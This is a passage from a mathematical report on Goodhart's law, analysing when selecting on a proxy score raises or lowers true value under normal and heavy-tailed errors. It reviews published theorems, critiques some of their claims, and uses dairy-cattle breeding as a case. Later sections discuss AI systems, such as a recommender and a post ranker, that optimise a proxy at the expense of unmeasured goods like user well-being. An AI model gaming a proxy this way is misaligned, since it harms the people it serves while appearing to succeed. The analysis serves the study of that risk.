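The distributions of V and X are the same in every row, and only their pairing changes. At the extreme, c = −2, the error is exactly −2V and the score is −V, so the selector picks the candidate with the lowest V of the hundred and loses 2.51.

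The sign changes when the correlation between value and error reaches −√(a/b). If the errors have ten times the standard deviation of the values, this threshold is −0.1. Selecting on a very noisy proxy can therefore do harm even if the proxy has only a slight tendency to overrate bad candidates.

The loss grows without limit as n increases, because m_n keeps growing, even though normal distributions have very light tails. Light tails are therefore safe only if error and value are independent or some further condition holds, which for jointly normal variables is c > −a.

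This failure is easier to detect than the one in the four-answer example. At c = −1.5 the proxy correlates negatively with value from the start, and even best-of-two loses 0.20. An employer who compared scores with later performance in a random sample of applicants would see that those with higher scores tended to perform worse.

### When negative correlation does no harm

With the variances swapped, so that a = 4 and b = 1, the gain is positive for every possible covariance and hardly changes over most of the range.

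| c | Correlation of V and X | Gain per unit of selection | Expected V per point of score (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| −1.6 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 1.33 |
| −2 | −1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Kwa and colleagues simulated the case in the top row, among others. They drew V and X independently from normal distributions with standard deviations 2 and 1, respectively, and used best-of-n with n up to 65,536. Average V kept rising as n increased, as the formula predicts. The formula gives an average of about 7.7 at the largest n.

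As c decreases from zero, the gain falls and then rises. The slope of (a + c)/√s with respect to c is (b + c)/s^(3/2), so the gain is lowest at c = −b, where it equals √(a − b). When c is below −2ab/(a + b), which is −1.6 here, negative dependence gives a larger gain than independence. At c = −2 the error is −V/2 and the score is V/2, so the score ranks candidates perfectly even though every score is wrong and the worst candidates have the largest errors.

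Under exponential reweighting with a fixed β, this perfect ranking gives a gain of only 2β, compared with 4β under the independent benchmark, because the scores vary less. The developer can make up the difference by raising β. For the same KL divergence, the perfect ranking gives the larger gain, as in the table.

Whether the negative correlation is harmless depends on how small the errors are. At its lowest point, the gain is √(1 − (b/a)²) times the benchmark gain. The shortfall is 3% if the error variance is a quarter of the value variance, 13% if it is half and 56% if it is nine tenths. If b is larger than a, a more negative c always lowers the gain.

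At the lowest point, c = −b, the proxy is a calibrated prediction, meaning that candidates who score u have an average value of u. Good forecasters aim for this, even though it makes their errors negatively correlated with the true value. In a calibrated prediction, the error X has zero covariance with the score U. Since V = U − X, the covariance of X with the value V is minus the variance of X.

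Hyslop and Imbens (2001) make this point in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* about data that are optimal predictions of the true values. The classical model of measurement error assumes that the error is independent of the true value. If the recorded values are optimal predictions, the error is instead uncorrelated with the recorded value and necessarily correlated with the true value. In the working-paper version, they suggest that survey answers might be like this because respondents who know they are unsure may take a question about a quantity as a request for their best estimate.

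Interviewers can do the same. Suppose an interviewer's impression of an applicant is V plus independent noise with variance 4/3, and V has mean zero and variance 4. The best estimate of V is three quarters of the impression. The covariance of error and value is 0 if the interviewer reports the impression and −1 if the interviewer reports the best estimate, as in the middle row of the table. Both reports rank the applicants in the same order, so the employer hires the same people.

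The sign of this covariance depends partly on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by a positive λ changes the covariance of error and value to λ(a + c) − a. For any proxy that correlates positively with value, this is negative when λ is small and positive when λ is large, even though the best-of-n selection is the same for every λ. A negative correlation between error and value is therefore weak evidence of a bad proxy. Rescaling the scores does not change the correlation between proxy and value.

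Calibration protects against reversal under any distribution, even one with heavy tails. If candidates with any given score have an average value equal to that score, then raising the expected score raises expected value by the same amount. But calibration has to hold at the highest scores, where there are few candidates to check, and in the population from which the selector draws. Shrinking all scores by a common factor doesn't calibrate them if the highest ones come mostly from bad candidates.

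### The claim that dependence does not matter

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) aims to remove the independence assumption made in earlier work, particularly in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The 2024 paper focuses on the correlation between proxy and goal among candidates in the top fraction by proxy score. It calls the outcome weak Goodhart if that correlation comes close to zero and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative.

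Majka and El-Mhamdi add a category for proxies that stop correlating with the goal among the selected candidates while the goal keeps rising. They call it "benign". In their classification, Goodhart's law is strong if the expected goal falls to its minimum. They write G for V, M for U and ξ for X. For jointly normal G and ξ with Var(G) > Var(ξ), their Lemma 3.1 is

E[G | M > m] ~ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) as m → ∞,

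where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. This follows from the formula for E[V | U = u], because candidates who pass a very high threshold mostly pass it by very little.

Their Theorem 3.1 gives the correlation among those who pass:

Corr(G, M | M > m) ~ (a + c)√s / (m√(ab − c²)).

This tends to zero as m grows. Scores above a high threshold are close together, with a standard deviation of roughly s/m. The remainder R is independent of the score, so its variance, (ab − c²)/s, does not shrink. Differences in value among candidates above the threshold therefore come increasingly from R, which the score does not measure.

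With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the correlation between score and value is 0.89 among all candidates, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.35 among the top millionth. Average value is 4.8 in the top 1% and 8.9 in the top millionth. Interview scores can therefore barely predict performance among the people an employer hired even if the interviews were useful, because selection alone can weaken the correlation.

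The results so far are sound, but the paper draws too general a claim from them. According to its abstract, if goal and error are both light-tailed, "dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". A summary table also lists the light-tailed case as benign, with no assumption of independence. But the claim depends on the condition Var(G) > Var(ξ), which the abstract omits. If a > b, then c ≥ −√(ab) > −a, so a + c must be positive.

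Without the variance condition, the conclusion can fail. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient in Lemma 3.1 is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so expected value above a high threshold t is about −t/4. This falls to minus infinity as t grows, which is strong Goodhart by the paper's definition. The appendix restates the lemma without the variance condition and requires only that |c| < √(ab). The formula is still correct, but it no longer implies that expected value rises.

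The condition is also stronger than necessary. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −0.5, error varies much more than value, but a + c is positive and expected value still rises without limit. This happens exactly when c > −a, which means that proxy and value are positively correlated. The weaker condition matters because many proxies of interest stand in for things that are hard to judge, and their errors could easily vary more than the values do.

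The abstract also extends the claim to light-tailed goals and errors in general, although the proofs cover only jointly normal ones. The four-answer example contradicts this general claim, because its variables are bounded and bounded variables have the lightest tails possible. For heavy-tailed errors, the paper analyses a case in which dependence changes the outcome.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed fractions

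Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that negative covariance improves the expected goal, but the table for a = 4 and b = 1 shows a lower gain at c = −1 than at c = 0. Both results are correct because the two comparisons hold different quantities fixed.

The paper compares candidates above the same threshold m, where the coefficient k = (a + c)/s determines expected value. The slope of k with respect to c is (b − a)/s², so if a > b, as the paper requires, a more negative covariance raises k. The paper explains that good candidates then tend to have low errors, so a candidate who reaches the threshold must have an especially high value. When c is below −b, k is greater than 1, and candidates' values are on average higher than their scores.

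But negative covariance also reduces the variance of the scores, so fewer candidates reach the same threshold. Take a threshold of 6 with a = 4 and b = 1:

| | c = 0 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates above 6 | 0.36% | 0.027% |
| Expected V above 6 | 5.35 | 6.44 |
| Expected V in the top 1% | 4.77 | 4.62 |

Candidates who pass have a mean true value about 1.1 higher at c = −1 than at c = 0, but only about a fourteenth as many pass. Finding one who scores above 6 takes about 270 draws on average at c = 0 and about 3,760 at c = −1. Much of the apparent benefit of negative covariance comes from this extra search. If an employer hires the top 1% in both cases, negative covariance lowers the expected value of those hired by 0.15.

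Comparing at a fixed fraction is usually fairer, because the cost depends on the number of applicants or generated answers. A fixed threshold suits someone who has an absolute standard and will search until something meets it. Even then, negative covariance helps only if a > b. If b > a, it lowers expected value at a fixed threshold too, and if a = b, k is 1/2 for every c.

### Why jointly normal variables never reverse

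The conditional average E[V | U = u] is a straight line through the origin with slope (a + c)/s. The slope is positive if proxy and value are positively correlated, so any rule that gives higher scores more weight raises expected value, and stronger selection raises it further. For jointly normal variables with this positive correlation, negative dependence between value and error may shrink the gain, but stronger selection never turns it into a loss.

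Joint normality matters here because V and X can each be normal without being jointly normal, and then a reversal is possible. Let V be standard normal, and let the error X be 3V if V lies between −1.4 and 1.4, and −3V otherwise. Because V is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign for extreme values leaves X normal, with standard deviation 3. The error's correlation with value is −0.16, and the proxy's is 0.17.

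Ordinary candidates score 4V, so the score ranks them perfectly, but none of them can reach 5.6. Extreme candidates score −2V, so everyone who scores above 5.6 has V below −2.8. The top 10% by score have an average value of about +0.4, but the top 0.26% average −3.1. Under the independent benchmark, these averages are about +0.6 and +1.0. Even if an evaluator measured both variances, confirmed that both distributions were normal and found a positive correlation, the highest scores could still belong to the candidates with the lowest values.

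The straight-line relationship between score and average value therefore prevents a reversal, but having value and error each normally distributed does not guarantee that relationship.

### Milk yield and fertility in dairy cattle

Animal breeders have long used the normal formula to predict how selecting on one trait changes another. The change in the second trait, in standard deviations, is the amount of selection times the correlation between the traits. The relevant correlation for breeding is the *genetic* one, between the inherited parts of the two traits.

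US Holstein cows have been selected for milk yield for decades, and they show the effect on a large scale. In *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004) estimated a genetic correlation of 0.38 between milk yield and "days open", the number of days between calving and the next pregnancy, so higher yield tends to go with lower fertility. Based on their figures, the genetic standard deviation of a closely related interval is about 15 days, so each genetic standard deviation gained in yield should add roughly six days open.

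Milk yield, treated as a proxy for fertility, is on the wrong side of the turning point because its correlation with fertility was negative from the start, though breeders were selecting for milk itself. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 1964 and 2004, annual yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow, and cows came to need about 30 more days to conceive. Both changes were nearly linear, as the normal formula would predict for steady selection with a constant correlation.

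Ma and colleagues conclude that selection caused this decline in fertility. The University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, under the same management as a line that it selected for yield. Ma and colleagues report that yield and pregnancy rate stayed unchanged in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Because the two lines were managed in the same way, comparing them separates the effect of selection from that of better feeding, larger herds or other changes on farms, which might have caused part of the decline.

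The national data suggest a smaller effect. VanRaden and colleagues found that the genetic trends matched the expected side effect of selecting for yield but explained only about 40% of the observed decline in fertility. The Minnesota comparison is better evidence that selection lowers fertility, since it holds management constant, but the national estimate draws on more than 16 million cows and is probably a better guide to how much of the national decline was genetic.

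One genetic cause of such a correlation is known in Nordic Red cattle, another group of breeds. *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production* (Kadri, Sahana et al., 2014) traced poor fertility in these cattle to a missing stretch of DNA. Embryos that inherit the deletion from both parents die, while animals with one copy have a genetic advantage in milk yield. The researchers attribute the deletion's persistence to this advantage, and found it in as many as 32% of Finnish animals.

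US breeders eventually changed their proxy, a national selection index that had focused on production. They added longevity in 1994 and fertility in 2003. Longevity has a genetic correlation of −0.59 with days open in the data of VanRaden and colleagues, so selecting for it improves fertility indirectly. If breeders could observe genetic values exactly, selecting on an index of yield plus w times longevity, both measured in genetic standard deviations, would leave days open unchanged at w = 0.38/0.59, or about 0.64. A larger weight would improve fertility and still raise yield.

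The actual index contained other traits and relied on imperfect estimates, but fertility responded in the predicted direction. The genetic decline in Holstein fertility nearly stopped after 1994. Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, by a geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, dates the turning point in observed fertility to 2000 and reports that the genetic trends in yield and fertility are now both favourable. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that observed pregnancy rates have risen faster than the genetic trend since 2000 and attributes part of the improvement to better management, including scheduled insemination programmes.

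## Proofs for heavy-tailed errors

When true value V and error are jointly normal, expected V is proportional to the score, so if selection helps at first, it keeps helping. Heavy-tailed errors usually break that proportionality. At very high scores, nearly all of the score is error, so expected V depends on which candidates have the largest errors. If error is independent of V, those candidates are typical, and expected V returns to its mean. If the largest errors occur in candidates with low V, expected V can end up far below its starting point.

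### When true value is bounded

Suppose V lies between 0 and some maximum H, and P(X > x) falls as x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Then

E[V | U > t] − E[V | X > t] → 0 as t → ∞.

In words, selecting on a very high score gives the same average value as selecting on a very large error.

Every candidate with error X > t passes the threshold t, because V is never negative. Every candidate who passes has X > t − H, because V is at most H. Candidates with X > t therefore make up at least P(X > t) / P(X > t − H) of those who pass. For a power law, this ratio is about (1 − H/t)^α, which tends to 1 as t grows. Since V is bounded and the remaining candidates' share tends to 0, their effect on the average of V also tends to 0.

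This argument does not assume that error is independent of value. If they are independent, E[V | X > t] equals the ordinary mean of V, but if very large errors fall mainly on poor candidates, both it and the limit are lower than that mean. Kwa made the same point in an online discussion of the 2024 paper, writing that without independence, expected value depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are.

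A modest difference in the size of errors can have a large effect. Suppose half of the applicants are candid and have a true value of 70, while the other half are bluffers with a true value of 40. Everyone's error has a power-law tail with α = 3, but the tail starts at 10 for candid applicants and at 20 for bluffers. Doubling the error scale multiplies the chance of any given large error by 2³ = 8, so bluffers make up eight ninths of the applicants with huge errors. Average true value falls from 55 among all applicants to 43.3 in the limit.

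Mild selection still raises the average true value. An employer who sets the threshold at 85 keeps the top 19% of applicants, whose true values average 63, compared with 55 for all applicants. At a threshold of 100, the employer keeps 3.7%, and candid applicants and bluffers pass equally often, so the average is back to 55. At 200, only 0.12% pass, and they average 46. If the same errors were assigned to applicants at random, the top 0.12% would average about 59, and the average would approach 55 from above as selection became stricter.

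Predicting the limit in practice requires estimating the average true value of candidates with extreme errors. Heffernan and Tawn (2004), in *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values*, point out that earlier methods for this kind of problem relied on limits in which all the variables become large together. They consider this inappropriate when extremes of all the variables are unlikely to occur together, or when only some of the variables are extreme, as with a huge error on a poor candidate. They instead model the other variables conditional on one of them being extreme. For a proxy, this would mean checking the true value of the most overrated candidates, who are rare and often hard to identify.

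### Errors that come at the expense of value

A lower bound on value also limits the loss. To remove the bound, let V = W − kX, where W is light-tailed and independent of X, and k is between 0 and 1. The score is then U = W + (1 − k)X. For example, X could be an applicant's bluster. Each unit of bluster raises the interview score by 1 − k and lowers the value of hiring the applicant by k.

Because W is light-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a very large X. To reach a score of t by error alone, X has to exceed t/(1 − k). With a power law, the average error above a level x is α/(α − 1) times x. When t is large, therefore,

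E[V | U > t] ≈ −(k/(1 − k)) · (α/(α − 1)) · t.

The loss grows in proportion to the threshold. With α = 3 and k = 0.2, value falls by 0.375 points for each point added to the threshold.

In best-of-n, the loss depends on the largest of n errors. If P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, the largest error averages close to Γ(1 − 1/α) · n^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, so the loss grows as n^(1/α). With α = 3 and n = 1,000, the largest error averages 1.354 × 10, or about 13.5, which at k = 0.2 lowers value by 2.7 points. Using eight times as many draws roughly doubles this loss. If W is standard normal, it still influences which draw is selected, and a fuller calculation puts expected V at about −2.2, compared with −0.3 before selection. Under the independent benchmark, best-of-1,000 raises expected V to about +0.1.

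With the same numbers, keeping the top fraction p gives these averages:

| Share kept | Expected V | Expected V, errors paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Top 10% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Top 0.1% | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Top 0.01% | −6.3 | −0.2 |
| Top millionth | −30 | −0.3 |

An employer who hired the top 10% would see almost no sign of a problem, because the true gain is 1.2, compared with 1.3 under random pairing. The gain is largest near 10%. It almost disappears by the top 1%, and under stricter selection expected V is roughly −0.3 · p^(−1/3).

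The correlations look good too, at only −0.17 between value and error and 0.71 between proxy and value. If the variables were jointly normal, the 0.71 correlation would guarantee that stronger selection kept raising expected value. Here, stronger selection can still cause unlimited loss, because most candidates have small errors and the correlation mainly reflects those candidates.

A larger k makes the eventual damage worse but delays it. At k = 0.9 a unit of error adds only 0.1 to the score, so X has to be very large before it outweighs differences in W. Once it does, true value falls sharply, averaging about −133 in the top millionth. At k = 1 the problem disappears, because the score is just W. Large errors still coincide with terrible values, but selection doesn't favor them. Damage can grow without limit only if the proxy rewards whatever causes it.

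This matters for a conjecture in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a proxy might have no heavy upper tail while the goal and the error both do. The upper tail of the error would then be essentially the lower tail of the goal. They infer that the harm from over-optimization may depend mostly on which side of the goal's distribution has the thicker tail, but they call this discussion speculative because their theorems for independent errors don't cover it. The case k = 1 fits their description, but selection on the proxy does no harm there. A heavy lower tail of value is dangerous only if very bad candidates also tend to get high scores.

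### How fast the loss can grow

In the model V = W − kX, value gets a power-law lower tail from X. If value has a thinner lower tail, disastrous candidates are rarer and the loss grows more slowly, however heavy-tailed the errors are.

Suppose V and Z are jointly normal, each standard normal, with a correlation of −0.2, and the error is an increasing function of Z with the same power-law tail as before (α = 3). The top fraction p of candidates by error are then also the top fraction p by Z, and their expected V is −0.2 times their average Z. For small p this is close to −0.2 · √(2 ln(1/p)). The top millionth by score have an average V of about −1, compared with −30 in the earlier model. Selecting the top 10^(−12) would lower this only to about −1.4.

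The value distribution also limits the loss, because heavy-tailed errors can lead a selector to the worst candidates but cannot lower those candidates' values. If V is standard normal, the lowest millionth of candidates averages −4.95, so the average value of the top millionth by score cannot fall below that, however errors are paired with values. If V is bounded, the loss cannot exceed the distance between the mean and the lowest possible value.

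Selection can still do unlimited damage when V is normal, since √(ln(1/p)) has no upper bound. But knowing that the limit is minus infinity is little help in estimating a real selector's loss. When the selector picks one candidate in a million, the losses in the two models differ by a factor of 30.

### Why the scores may not reveal the dependence

Results from insurance and finance mathematics suggest that an evaluator often can't detect this kind of dependence from the distribution of scores. Tang (2006), in *Insensitivity to Negative Dependence of the Asymptotic Behavior of Precise Large Deviations*, studied sums of heavy-tailed variables that tend not to be large together. He required that the probability of all the variables exceeding given levels be at most the product of their separate probabilities, and likewise for all of them falling below given levels.

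He assumes that the variables share one distribution with mean zero and a tail of a type that includes power laws. As the number n of variables grows, the chance that their sum exceeds a high level x approaches n times the chance that a single variable does. The same is true of independent variables. In both cases, very large sums come from one enormous term, so negative dependence among the terms doesn't change how common such sums are.

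Value and error rarely share a distribution, so the theorem does not carry over directly to proxies, but the example with bluffers behaves in the same way. Scores above 1,000 occur about 5.1 times per million applicants there, compared with about 5.3 times under random pairing. However, the average value among these high scorers is about 44 with bluffers and 55 under random pairing. An insurer only needs to know how likely a huge total is, so it helps that the pairing has little effect on that probability, but someone selecting on a proxy needs to know how much of the total is value and how much is error.

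Tang's theorem requires that the chance of a value below −x, multiplied by x, become negligible compared with the chance of a value above x. Otherwise, in his proof, an equally huge negative term could offset a huge positive one. V = W − kX fails the analogous requirement. At k = 0.2 and α = 3, the lower tail of V is 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the upper tail of X, and this fraction does not shrink as x grows. The −kX term cancels part of every large error, so high scores are only 0.8³, or about 51%, as common as under random pairing. An evaluator could recognize this shortfall only by knowing the distribution of the errors.

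Related work has studied when this insensitivity fails. *Sums of Dependent Nonnegative Random Variables with Subexponential Tails* studies how strongly nonnegative terms can depend on each other before the tail of their sum changes. *Asymptotic results for tail probabilities of sums of dependent heavy-tailed random variables* (2011) gives examples in which the usual relations may fail when terms can be negative or dependent, then investigates conditions that restore them.

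### An exponential goal with a coupled error

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a model in which negative dependence drives expected value to its minimum. The goal G (V here) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative. The error X has a smallest possible value η, and b determines how heavy its tail is. Given G = g, the quantity (X/η)^(b−1) − 1 is also exponential, with mean 1/g, so low values of G tend to come with large errors.

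At value g, the probability of an error above x is e^(−g((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)). Multiplying by the density of G, which is e^(−g), leaves e^(−gr), where r = (x/η)^(b−1). Two facts follow:

- Integrating over all g gives P(X > x) = 1/r = (η/x)^(b−1), so the error has a power-law tail with index b − 1.
- Among candidates with errors above x, the density of G is proportional to e^(−gr). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/r, so their average value is also (η/x)^(b−1).

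At high scores the goal is tiny and the score is practically all error. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the corresponding result for the proxy M:

E[G | M > m] ~ (η/m)^(b−1) as m → ∞.

With independent error, the limit would be the ordinary mean, 1. They say the result includes an earlier finding by El-Mhamdi and Hoang that heavy-tailed error drives the expected goal to 0. The 2024 paper does not find this for independent errors. In its example with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to its unselected average.

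Part of the confusion comes from the word "strong", which in the 2024 paper means a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates. This can happen even with independent power-law errors. A candidate with a lower goal value needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors tend to overshoot by more when the required error is larger. The lowest-value selected candidates therefore have the highest scores on average, although the selected group as a whole is no worse than the population. A negative correlation among selected candidates is thus not evidence of a negative true gain.

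Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that lighter-tailed errors do more harm, because (η/m)^(b−1) falls faster as m grows when b is larger. With η = 1 and a threshold of m = 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. But a lemma in their appendix shows that the share of candidates above the threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so this example compares the top 1% with the top 0.01%.

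If we select a fixed fraction p of candidates, their expected goal is about p for any b. For example, the top 1% by proxy average about 0.01 with either tail. Changing b stretches or compresses the errors but keeps their order, so the same candidates have the largest errors. The harm comes entirely from the pairing of large errors with low true values. The lowest 1% of an exponential distribution average about 0.005, so selecting on this proxy is only slightly better than deliberately choosing the worst candidates.

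In the model V = W − kX, heavier tails do more harm at a fixed number of draws. For k = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the formula for the loss from the largest error gives 2.7 points at α = 3 and 11 points at α = 2. This happens because each extra unit of error in this model lowers value by a fixed amount, so a heavier error tail makes the lower tail of V heavier too. Neither model supports a general rule that lighter tails are worse.

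### Unlimited loss from unbiased errors

An earlier example showed that selection can do harm even if the error averages zero at every level of value. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6, the variance of the error is also the same at every level and only the shape of its tail changes, yet expected value still falls to minus infinity.

The value V is never positive, and −V is exponential with mean 1. At a given value v, the error takes a fixed negative value half of the time. The rest of the time it comes from a power law with tail index

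3 + 1/(1 − v).

At v = 0 the index is 4, and it falls towards 3 as v goes to minus infinity. The worse the candidate, the heavier the tail. The proof then sets the scale of the power law and the fixed negative value so that, at every v, the mean is zero and the variance is ε². (The printed density omits the weight of one half on the power law, and the printed negative value is twice as large as it should be. With both corrected, the mean and variance come out as claimed, and the rest of the proof is unaffected.)

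To see what happens at a high threshold m, write h for −v, the badness of a candidate. Candidates with badness h have density e^(−h), and their chance of passing is roughly proportional to m^(−3 − 1/(1+h)). Apart from the factor m^(−3), which is common to everyone, their weight among those selected is

exp(−h − ln m/(1 + h)).

The first term reflects the rarity of very bad candidates, and the second lowers the weight of good candidates because their error tails are thinner. The weight is highest where (1 + h)² = ln m, or h = √(ln m) − 1. The spread of h around this peak grows only as (ln m)^(1/4), more slowly than the peak moves, so expected V falls as about −√(ln m). This rate is this report's own estimate. The published proof shows only that expected V falls at least as fast as a small constant times ε√(ln m), which is enough for the theorem.

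At this rate, the loss grows without limit but extremely slowly. With ε = 1, expected V falls from −1 before selection to about −2 among the top billionth, and it reaches −10 only at a threshold of around 10^45. If the same values were paired with the errors in the worst possible way, expected V among the top billionth would be about −22. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result "infinitely harmful", which correctly describes the limit, but nobody can select hard enough to get near it.

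The mechanism can act much faster than in this construction. Suppose 1% of candidates are bad and their errors exceed x with probability x^(−3), compared with x^(−4) for the rest. The odds that an error above x belongs to a bad candidate are x/99, so bad candidates are in the majority among errors above about 100. In the example with candid applicants and bluffers, both groups had the same tail index, so the ratio of their large errors stayed at 8. If the indices differ even slightly, the ratio grows without limit and the group with the heavier tail eventually takes every place.

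Ordinary validation of a proxy can therefore miss a risk. Confirming that the errors are unbiased and equally variable for good and bad candidates rules out the most familiar kinds of dependence, but Theorem 6 shows that very strong selection could still do harm. A difference in tail index is also hard to estimate without many examples of extreme error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a small simulation in which dependence arises from a mistaken model. A recommendation algorithm chooses content for a user over 100 rounds, and the user asks each time for more or less of some quality. The user's current preference is a mixture of a fixed preference and the content already seen. The developer's proxy overstates the weight of the fixed preference tenfold, so it understates how easily the algorithm changes the user's tastes. The candidate algorithms differ only in the size of their adjustment steps.

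Among 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the true goal. The one that scored highest on the proxy got 61,099 there but only 986 on the true goal, so more than 98% of its proxy score was error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the errors appeared to be heavy-tailed, but they caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice. The example still shows that one wrong parameter can produce heavy-tailed errors, even without random noise in the measurement.

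### When the covariance still decides the direction

Some heavy-tailed distributions keep the straight-line relationship that protects jointly normal variables. Multiplying jointly normal V and X with mean zero by the same positive random factor S, independent of them, makes both heavy-tailed if S is occasionally enormous. The multivariate t distribution arises in this way. It belongs to the broader family of elliptical distributions, named for their elliptical contours of equal probability.

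At any fixed S the variables are jointly normal, so expected V at score u is u(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of V and X and c is their covariance. S multiplies all three by the same factor, which cancels, so the formula holds at every S and also when S is unknown. As in the normal case, strong selection raises expected V without limit if c is greater than −a and lowers it without limit if c is less than −a. Tail weight affects only how fast expected V changes. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, best-of-1,000 selection lowers expected V by about 1.1 if the variables are normal and by about 2.8 if they follow a multivariate t distribution with α = 3.

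Shuffling the errors to pair them randomly with true values also removes the shared factor S, so extreme values and extreme errors no longer tend to occur in the same candidates. The next table gives the true gain divided by the gain under the independent benchmark, at the same small selected fraction, again for a = 1 and b = 4.

| c | Correlation of V and X | Normal | Multivariate t, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
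| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −1.53 |

At a correlation of −0.25, the gain with heavy tails is about 8% larger than if the errors were independent. When errors are independent, a very high score comes from one huge draw of either value or error. The errors have twice the spread of the values, so that draw is eight times as likely to be an error. With a shared factor, the same candidates have both extreme values and extreme errors, and among them the score remains informative about value.

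A shared factor is plausible for the ambitious plans that Thomas and Kwa mention, since such plans probably have larger effects and larger errors. But the elliptical model also assumes that value and error are related in the same way for ambitious plans as for modest ones. If the most ambitious plans are the ones whose authors conceal the most, we can infer little about them from the covariance among ordinary plans.

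Heavy tails alone therefore don't determine the direction of the effect. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI, partly because "strong" Goodhart is plausibly the default. By this they mean that true utility becomes negatively correlated with the proxy under strong optimization and may fall without bound. They reason that the gap between proxy and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome.

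The proofs do not show that those conditions are narrow. Replacing V = W − kX with V = W + kX gives an unlimited gain instead of an unlimited loss, with the same tails and the same amount of algebra. Which model is closer to the truth is an empirical question that depends on whether the most overrated candidates are bad or good. Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is stronger. In the table for V = W − 0.2X, results for the top 10% give hardly any warning about the top 0.1%.

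### Errors confined to moderate values

In the counterexample from the 2023 comment thread, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 only when V is between −1 and 1. Expected V tends to 1 as selection on the proxy gets stronger. The tail probabilities explain both this limit and the slow convergence to it.

A candidate with no error passes a high threshold t only if V exceeds t, and the probability of this falls as e^(−t²/2). A candidate at the top of the middle band, where V = 1, needs an error above t − 1, whose probability falls only as e^(−(t−1)²/8). Nearly everyone who passes therefore comes from the band. Within the band, a candidate with V = v is about e^(−(1−v)t/4) times as likely to pass as one with V = 1. As t grows, the average distance of those selected from the top of the band shrinks as about 4/t, so their expected V is about 0.8 at t = 20 and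 0.96 at t = 100.

With heavy-tailed errors in the band, the limit would be 0. Under a power law, an error of t + 1 is almost as likely as one of t − 1, so candidates throughout the band pass about equally often and their true values average 0. Pairing the errors at random would also give a limit of 0, so the dependence would not affect the limit.

### The limits compared

For each model, the table gives the limit of expected V as selection on the proxy becomes arbitrarily strong. The independent limit uses the same values and errors, paired at random.

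| Model | Independent limit | Dependent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded V, power-law error | Ordinary mean | Mean among candidates with huge errors |
| Candid applicants and bluffers | 55 | 43.3 |
| V = W − kX with 0 < k < 1, power-law X | Ordinary mean | −∞, growing as n^(1/α) under best-of-n |
| Normal V, power-law error linked to it through a normal variable | Ordinary mean | −∞, growing as √(ln n) |
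| Exponential goal with coupled power-law error | 1 | 0, with an average of about p in the top fraction p |
| Theorem 6: mean-zero errors of equal variance, heavier tails at low V | −1 | −∞, as about −√(ln m) at threshold m |
| Multivariate t with power-law tails | +∞ | +∞ if c > −a, ordinary mean if c = −a, −∞ if c < −a |
| Normal error only for V between −1 and 1 | +∞ | 1 |
| Power-law error only for V between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

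## Models in which measured and unmeasured goods compete for resources

The proofs so far assume a relation between error and value. In the model V = W − kX, for example, they assume that each unit of bluster lowers value by k. A limited budget can explain such a relation. A school that spends more hours on tested subjects has fewer hours for everything else, so the same decision raises the score and reduces the work that the score doesn't measure.

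### Features and a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of features, each with a lower bound. True value increases with every feature. So does a cost function, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed budget. The designer of an AI system gives it a proxy that depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those. The system then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. (They write U for true value, which is V here.)

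One example is a system that ranks posts for users. True value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. True value is highest, at 20, when each feature equals 5. But well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

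Suppose revenue and engagement, the two proxy features, start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 18. If the system raises the proxy features together and takes no more from the other two than it needs, the total first rises to 20, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being both reach zero.

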